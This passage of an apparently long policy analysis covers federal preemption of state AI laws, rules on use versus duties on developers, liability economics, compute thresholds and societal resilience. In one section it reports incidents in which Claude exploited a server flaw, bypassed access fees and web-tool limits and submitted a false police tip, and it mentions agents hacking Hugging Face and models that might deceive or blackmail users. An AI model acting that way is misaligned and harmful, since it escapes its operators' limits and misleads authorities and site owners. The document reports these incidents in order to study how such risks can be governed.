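The reply is right about the missing word, and this refutes Bullock's claim that all of Colorado's law would fall. The deployer's duties to give notice, explain a decision and offer human review clearly concern use. But the reply understates the size of the exempt group. Section 121 is not limited to frontier models. A software firm that trains a small program to score CVs is also a model developer, because the program consists of weights calculated from data.

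Colorado requires such firms to tell their customers which categories of training data they used. A court could treat this requirement as a condition for offering a product, which states may regulate, or as a smaller version of AB 2013, which the sponsors say they would override.

| State law | What it requires | Likely effect of section 121 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Overridden, with federal duties in their place |
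| California AB 2013 | Developers post summaries of training data | Overridden |
| California SB 942 | Developers watermark images, video and audio | Partly overridden according to the sponsors, though the text is doubtful |
| Companion-chatbot laws in California and Idaho | Operators give notices and respond to signs of suicidal thinking | Survive |
| Colorado SB 26-189, deployers | Notice, explanation and human review | Survives |
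| Colorado SB 26-189, developers | Documentation for customers | Mostly survives, with training-data details in doubt |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | Operators stop users from making fake intimate images | Probably survives |

### Three harder cases

States that wanted to influence developers would probably write laws about release or use instead.

Suppose a state forbids the release of any model until an outside tester confirms that it cannot help someone make a biological weapon. The state could argue that it is regulating distribution, which section 121 allows. But the draft defines development to include testing a model before deployment and deciding whether it meets the safety threshold for release, so the law would regulate how developers do something that Congress had reserved. The law would closely resemble the one in the meat case, and courts would probably strike it down.

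A duty of care would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge. Suppose a state makes companies liable for failing to take reasonable care to stop a chatbot already on the market from injuring its users. A company could comply by adding filters, monitoring conversations or withdrawing the product. A jury might still blame it for poor testing before release, but juries can already do that in negligence and product-liability cases, which the draft preserves. It would be odd for a court to strike down a statute for allowing what the common law already allows. The statute would be more likely to be struck down if it listed the tests that count as reasonable care.

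The third case is a ban on a use that in practice forces retraining. Connecticut's limit on companion bots for minors may be an example. It regulates an offer to the public, a kind of regulation that section 121 protects. If companies can comply by adding filters and age checks, the law does not affect training. If they can comply only by retraining, the proposal would override the law under Bullock's reading. The reply questions whether a law about products "specifically" regulates model development merely because compliance requires changing the model.

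The answer would then depend on technical evidence that could change from year to year, as filters improve or users find ways around them. It could also differ between companies, because a firm that rents its model from another company cannot retrain it and can only add filters or keep minors out, while a developer that runs its own chatbot can do any of these. Future of Privacy Forum expects chatbot laws to be easy to preserve when they concern how companies offer a product, and hard to classify when they require changes to its training or design before release.

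### Objections and the sponsors' case

The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists labour unions and consumer advocates among the opponents. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that state lawmakers see it as another attempt to take away their power to legislate.

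Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn today's minimum standards into a federal ceiling. His group's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026) says it would freeze state laws protecting children, workers and consumers. This exaggerates the effect on most existing laws of that kind, which concern products in use or apply to everyone.

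The criticism is stronger for laws that states have not yet written. Bullock expects states to pass stricter rules on developers between 2027 and 2029 as models become more dangerous, and section 121 would block those rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it overrides. The draft fails that test on child safety because it limits what states can require of developers but adds no federal rules on the subject.

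The sponsors reply that the risks of AI cross state lines. Their joint Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, calls many of the state efforts serious work but argues that only a law written by both parties will last. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports supporters' argument that one baseline for frontier development would reduce fragmentation while states kept most of their power over deployment. Trahan's office adds that the three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the subject.

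Bullock himself makes a good argument for the federal part of the proposal. Illinois requires audits but gives nobody explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and because developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will compete by being lenient. CAISI could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke an auditor's licence. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with about $15 million now. Bullock would keep this framework but narrow section 121 so that it overrides only the state laws that the federal duties replace.

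### The Senate and Anthropic drafts

Two later proposals would also override state laws. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on the first, which the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz discussed with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. That proposal would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The second is a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

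| | House draft, June 2026 | Senate draft, September 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks models | Auditors with a federal licence | Still in dispute | Evaluators who need no licence |
| Power over releases | Attorneys general can seek injunctions against breaches | Government can block a model, and the company can challenge this in court | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
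| State laws | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Overrides state AI laws, with no published wording | Overrides some state laws |

The Senate and Anthropic drafts differ most in who has to go to court. Under the Senate plan, a company would have to sue to release a model that the government blocked. Under Anthropic's, the model could stay on the market until the government proved its case, which could be too late if releasing the model was itself dangerous.

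None of these proposals appears to have become law. The House text is still a discussion draft, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers doubt it can get through committee. Baeza Garcia's (2026) *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that House members from both parties introduced a separate bill in July 2026, based on the draft's audits and transparency reports.

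In early September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the Senate bill within a week. A day later, Gold (2026) described renewed disputes over how far it should go in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. By mid-September the senators had published no text, so nobody could sort state laws under the bill as they can under section 121. Anthropic said it would rewrite its own wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough."

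## Whether rules on use can replace duties on developers

The House draft would replace state rules on model development with federal ones, but some investors in AI want no special rules on development at all. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, makes that case for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### The case for leaving development alone

Perault argues that governments should punish people who break the law with AI, not regulate how models are built. He notes that legislators did not tell engineers how to design TCP/IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic, and that they can punish someone who attacks a neighbour with a hammer without a law on how to make hammers.

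This history is selective. Legislators do regulate how companies make a product when it can hurt people who cannot inspect it. Drug makers need approval before they sell a new drug. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up what Reed and colleagues describe as, in effect, a driving test for self-driving vehicles. An AI agent is more like a self-driving car than a hammer because it chooses its own steps towards a goal. Perault's principle suits an agent that holds a company's passwords much less well than a chatbot that drafts text for a person to read.

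Perault also argues that existing law covers most of the harm, because fraud, civil rights violations and deceptive business practices are illegal whatever tool people use. He is largely right about what is illegal. Rule 11 covered invented cases before ChatGPT existed, and the FCC fined Steve Kramer under a law on falsified phone numbers. But sexual deepfakes of adults needed new criminal statutes. Making something illegal may also do little to prevent it. Kramer has refused to pay the fine, and few rejected job applicants learn enough about the software to bring a discrimination claim.

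Perault accepts that prosecutors may need technical training and that agencies may need better ways to share information. He would also allow new laws that address a risk supported by evidence and do more good than harm. This evidence requirement weakens his position, because much of the evidence about a new model's dangers comes from its developer's own tests. If developers have no duty to test their models or publish the results, legislators may never get the evidence he wants them to wait for.

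His last argument is that rules on models would leave consumers with fewer developers to choose from, because a large company can put dozens of lawyers and engineers on compliance and a start-up can't. This is a good objection to laws with no size threshold, such as California's AB 2013 on training data, but a poor one to laws that reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Rules on use can burden far more companies, as Texas's HB 1709 would have done.

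Perault adds that rules on models do not protect consumers directly, since they do not change whether a fraudster is liable. Such rules can still make fraud harder to commit, for example by requiring voice-cloning companies to check that the speaker consents.

### Liability afterwards or rules beforehand

Economists have studied the same choice for other dangerous activities. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares making people pay for harm they have caused with setting safety rules in advance, and identifies four conditions that determine which works better.

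| Condition | Liability works better when | Safety rules work better when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The people taking the risk understand it best | A public authority understands it better |
| Ability to pay | The wrongdoer can afford the full damage | The damage could exceed everything the wrongdoer owns |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims know who harmed them | The harm is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace |
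| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so courts have few cases | Officials can check compliance cheaply |

Shavell (1983), the working paper behind the article, concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct limits. Rules on use can take either form. New York City's bias audit requirement applies before harm occurs, while Perault relies mostly on punishment afterwards.

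Fines deter less when few offenders are caught. Suppose a state fines people $20,000 for posting fake product reviews written by AI, and catches 1% of them. The average fine per offence is 0.01 × $20,000 = $200, so it deters only people who would gain less than $200. In general, if the chance of being caught is q, a fine F deters only people who would gain less than qF.

| Chance of being caught | Gains that a $20,000 fine deters | Fine needed to deter a $5,000 gain |
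|---|---|---|
| 1% | Under $200 | More than $500,000 |
| 10% | Under $2,000 | More than $50,000 |
| 50% | Under $10,000 | More than $10,000 |

Legislators cannot fix this by raising the fine, because few people who write fake reviews have half a million dollars. If an offender owns $8,000, any larger fine has the same effect as a fine of $8,000, and a 1% chance of being fined that amount deters only offenses that gain less than $80. This calculation leaves out conscience and the fear of a criminal record, which keep many people honest even when they are unlikely to be caught.

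The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose a developer could prevent $10 million of expected harm with a safeguard that costs $3 million. It would buy the safeguard if it expected to pay for all the harm. If only a fifth of the victims could trace the harm to the developer and win in court, it would expect to pay $2 million and save money by doing nothing. Bankruptcy has a similar effect. A company worth $200 million can lose no more than that, so liability gives it little more reason to prevent a $5 billion disaster than a $200 million one.

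The knowledge condition, by contrast, weighs against detailed technical standards. Developers know their models better than any agency does, and officials who wrote such standards would probably get some of them wrong and find others obsolete within a year. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack information and wrongdoers sometimes escape suit or cannot pay.

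### Who can still prevent the harm

How far rules on use can go depends on whether the user is in a position to prevent the harm.

| Harm | Who can best prevent it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A brief cites an invented case | The lawyer | Look the case up |
| A service bot poses as a person | The business running it | Add a notice |
| Hiring software disadvantages a group | The employer and the software maker | Limit the weight of the score; test the tool across many customers |
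| A chatbot makes fake nudes on request | The company running the chatbot | Block the request or the picture |
| A model deceives its users | The developer | Test and correct it in training |
| Spies steal an unreleased model | The developer | Guard it better |
| Criminals attack a hospital with a downloaded model | The hospital, and the developer before release | Patch the network; test before publishing |

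*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A spending limit and an employee's approval for each unusual order would have prevented most of this, so it makes sense to require deployers to supervise their agents.

Other failures begin before any deployer is involved. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) argues that rules on use are the wrong tool for deception and for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model acquires such tendencies in training, and its users generally cannot detect them. Users may also be the victims. If a model might blackmail its user, it makes no sense to make that user responsible for preventing it. The paper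 adds that legislators would have to list the dangerous uses in advance, which is very hard for a model with a wide and growing range of abilities.

When they wrote, the evidence for deception came mainly from experiments, and researchers disagreed about whether these predicted behaviour in ordinary use. Developers have since reported cases outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of misbehaviour during tests and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal and the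 behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

One of the forms was a tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model's message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

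When Claude bypassed site limits during Anthropic's internal tests, the developer was also the user and no person had meant any harm, as when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. Laws aimed at users therefore offered little help. It was also up to the developer to apply the remedy. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A customer whose own agent did the same thing could switch it off or restrict it, but could not retrain the model.

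Cyberattacks show the limits of punishing users. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to the news site CyberScoop. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other companies' models. Hacking was already a crime, but attackers are often abroad and do not expect to be caught, so they are in the top row of the table of fines. Developers can close accounts that resell access, but they can do almost nothing about a model already on the attacker's computer. The Centre said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so the organisations under attack could have done the most to prevent them.

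### What the frontier laws require

Three laws already put safety duties on developers of the most capable models. The laws identify those models mainly by a compute threshold, a minimum number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
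| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" |
| Safety work | Publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Much the same | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and secure it against theft |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
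| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

Both American laws apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 also requires a report on each new frontier model at release and protects employees who warn of dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

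The EU also imposes duties on developers of smaller general-purpose models. They must document their models for the companies that build on them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act has relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, while the code requires extensive measures against it.

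None of the three laws requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model. Developers write their own safety plans, which makes sense because they know much more than officials do. California can penalise a company for breaking its published promises, but a company can reduce that risk by promising less. Gardhouse and colleagues raise a similar worry about Europe, where developers' discretion and the industry's part in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents.

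The threshold for the incident duties is also very high. The Philadelphia case involved a false tip that the police marked as spam, which is far below California's threshold, so Anthropic published it by choice. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and also neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha blames incentives, since the company that prepares pays for it and everybody shares the benefit.

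#### Counting operations or counting money

Compute thresholds are getting worse at picking out dangerous models. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold counts only the computing used to train a model, not the computing used to run it. A model that answers a question many times, or reasons for longer before it answers, can match one that took far more training. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold, if the model does more work per question. Developers can also stay below the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many leading models of 2024 at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

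They would therefore regulate companies by size, an approach they call entity-based regulation. For example, the law could apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. Officials can track a company's spending more easily than its training methods, which keep changing. The approach also covers dangers that do not come from any one model, such as lax vetting of staff, the theft of a secret training technique, or a developer's use of its own unreleased model to trade on financial markets.

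A law could instead apply to any model that shows dangerous behaviour, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reject this because a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for it. Their own trigger could miss a small company that downloads a powerful model and strips out its safeguards, because that company might spend only a few thousand dollars. SB 53 counts both operations and revenue, but the company would escape it as well.

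Open-weight models are harder for any AI law to address. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, monitor their use or stop others from removing the safeguards through further training. Its last chance to prevent misuse is before release, when no user has yet done anything that a rule on use could punish. Unlike a rule on use, a duty to test before publishing applies at that stage. But the duty works only in countries that adopt it, and anyone can download a model from a developer that was not subject to it.

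### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A rule that binds the companies building on a model can also change how much its developer does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a mathematical game between a developer of a general-purpose model and a downstream company that adapts it for one field, such as medicine. The game has four steps:

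1. A regulator sets a minimum safety level for one company or both.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the product to a safety level b₀, at a cost of c₀b₀².
4. The downstream company raises the level to b₁, at a cost of c₁(b₁ − b₀)², or walks away, in which case neither company earns anything.

Revenue is r × b₁, so customers pay more for a safer product. Each further improvement costs more than the last because costs are quadratic.

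In the simplest case, c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the companies share the revenue equally. The developer then earns ½b₁ − b₀², and the downstream company earns ½b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)². Without regulation, each company stops adding safety when another unit would cost it more than the half unit of revenue it would receive. That happens when each has added 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.50.

The product already exceeds 0.49. But if the regulator requires the downstream company alone to reach at least that level, the developer can choose to do nothing, because it knows that the downstream company will have to reach 0.49 by itself and will still make a tiny profit. The developer then loses a little revenue and saves all its costs.

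| Rule | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream company must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Downstream company must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, downstream company 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the downstream company makes the product less safe. Below 0.375 the developer prefers to keep contributing. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this type of game, a minimum slightly below the unregulated level always makes the product less safe, however the companies split the revenue, as long as both get some. A minimum at or above that level never does, though the developer may still leave most of the work to the downstream company, as in the third row.

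The last row is more surprising because both companies earn more under strict rules than under none. They could not achieve this by agreement alone, because once the developer had paid for its own effort, the downstream company would gain by cutting back. A legal minimum for each company makes the agreement binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

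The result depends on strong assumptions. Real products do not have a single safety score, customers often can't judge safety and so may not pay for it, and some companies break the rules. The model also assumes that the downstream company can make up for whatever the developer neglects, which is doubtful for deception learned in training. If repairs cost the downstream company more, the developer has to do part of the work or lose the customer. A strict rule on deployers can therefore put market pressure on developers, as when an employer refuses to buy hiring software that comes without test results.

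The game also fits some use-side rules better than others, because it describes companies that adapt a model and sell the result, not a lawyer who buys a finished tool. Its results are theoretical and not supported by data from real companies. Still, they give a reason to doubt that moderate rules on downstream companies are a safe compromise between strict rules and none.

### Preparing for harm that gets through

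Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to stay widely available. If they are right, some people will misuse these models whatever the law requires of developers and users. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want a broad set of defences, of which aligning models is only one, and call societal resilience the most neglected. Resilience means that hospitals, banks, power companies and other institutions can withstand and recover from attacks and failures.

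An AI-written email might persuade a nurse to type her password into a fake page, but the attackers cannot log in with the password alone if the hospital also requires a physical key. If they get in another way, the hospital can restore its records from backups kept off the network without paying a ransom. Neither defence depends on which model wrote the email, who trained it or whether anyone can find the sender.

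This view follows from a broader one about how AI changes society. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by two of the three writers, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet. In their newer piece, Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how people and organisations change than on how the models improve. They want to reform institutions rather than shield them from AI, and they count bans on AI legal advice among the rules that protect existing arrangements at the public's expense. On that view, a ban on a particular use of AI can do harm even if everyone obeys it.

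Resilience imposes costs on people who did not create the risk. A small town's water company has to pay for better security because attackers have better tools, and it may lack the money or the staff. Some harms are also hard to recover from, such as an engineered disease that spreads before anyone has a vaccine, so prevention by developers matters more for the worst risks.

Institutions also add to the risk when they use AI themselves. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than operators can guard against the risks. Some resilience measures would be rules on use. For example, a requirement that a water company be able to run its pumps manually would apply to it as a deployer of AI. Such measures are also among the easier rules on use to enforce, since an inspector can ask the staff to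 run the plant by hand.

### What users and developers need from each other

Deployers can only manage risks they know about, and Reed and colleagues explain why they often don't know. A company earlier in the supply chain may keep a weakness confidential, or may not have noticed it. Other faults appear only when several companies' products work together. A documentation duty can make a developer disclose a weakness it has kept confidential, but it cannot reveal a fault that nobody has found.

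To correct those faults, developers need information from deployers. Suppose 40 clinics use the same software to read X-rays, and it misses fractures on images from one brand of scanner. Each clinic sees one or two misses and blames bad luck. If the clinics reported their misses, the developer would see the pattern and could correct the software for all of them. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the provider once the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

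*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to discrimination. Nobody can define a fair result for a model without knowing its use, so the authors ask developers and deployers each to gather and publish what they are best placed to learn. Developers would study how their training choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply. Deployers would disclose information about their users and test the system where they use it. The authors accept that disclosure guarantees nothing if people cannot act on it.

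Marks and logs make rules on use easier to enforce, which can greatly increase deterrence. If such records raised the chance of being caught for an AI-written fake review from 1% to 20%, the $20,000 fine would deter gains of up to $4,000 instead of $200. Without records, the same deterrence would require a $400,000 fine, which few offenders could pay.

Record-keeping reduces users' privacy. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users much more than monitoring training runs does, because the requests contain people's letters, medical worries and business plans. Record-keeping is also least useful against the most capable offenders, who can run an open model at home without keeping logs for the police to read. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing models while they run and finds that the technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. That readiness holds only if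 the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or moderate skill.

Agents make this exchange of information harder. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gap between what model developers, system sellers and deployers know, and that duties built on developers' disclosures do not solve the problem. A manual written at release describes the model as its developer tested it. If a travel company later connects the agent to its payment system, its customer files and another company's booking agent, the developer will not have tested that combination, and the travel company may not know what to test for.
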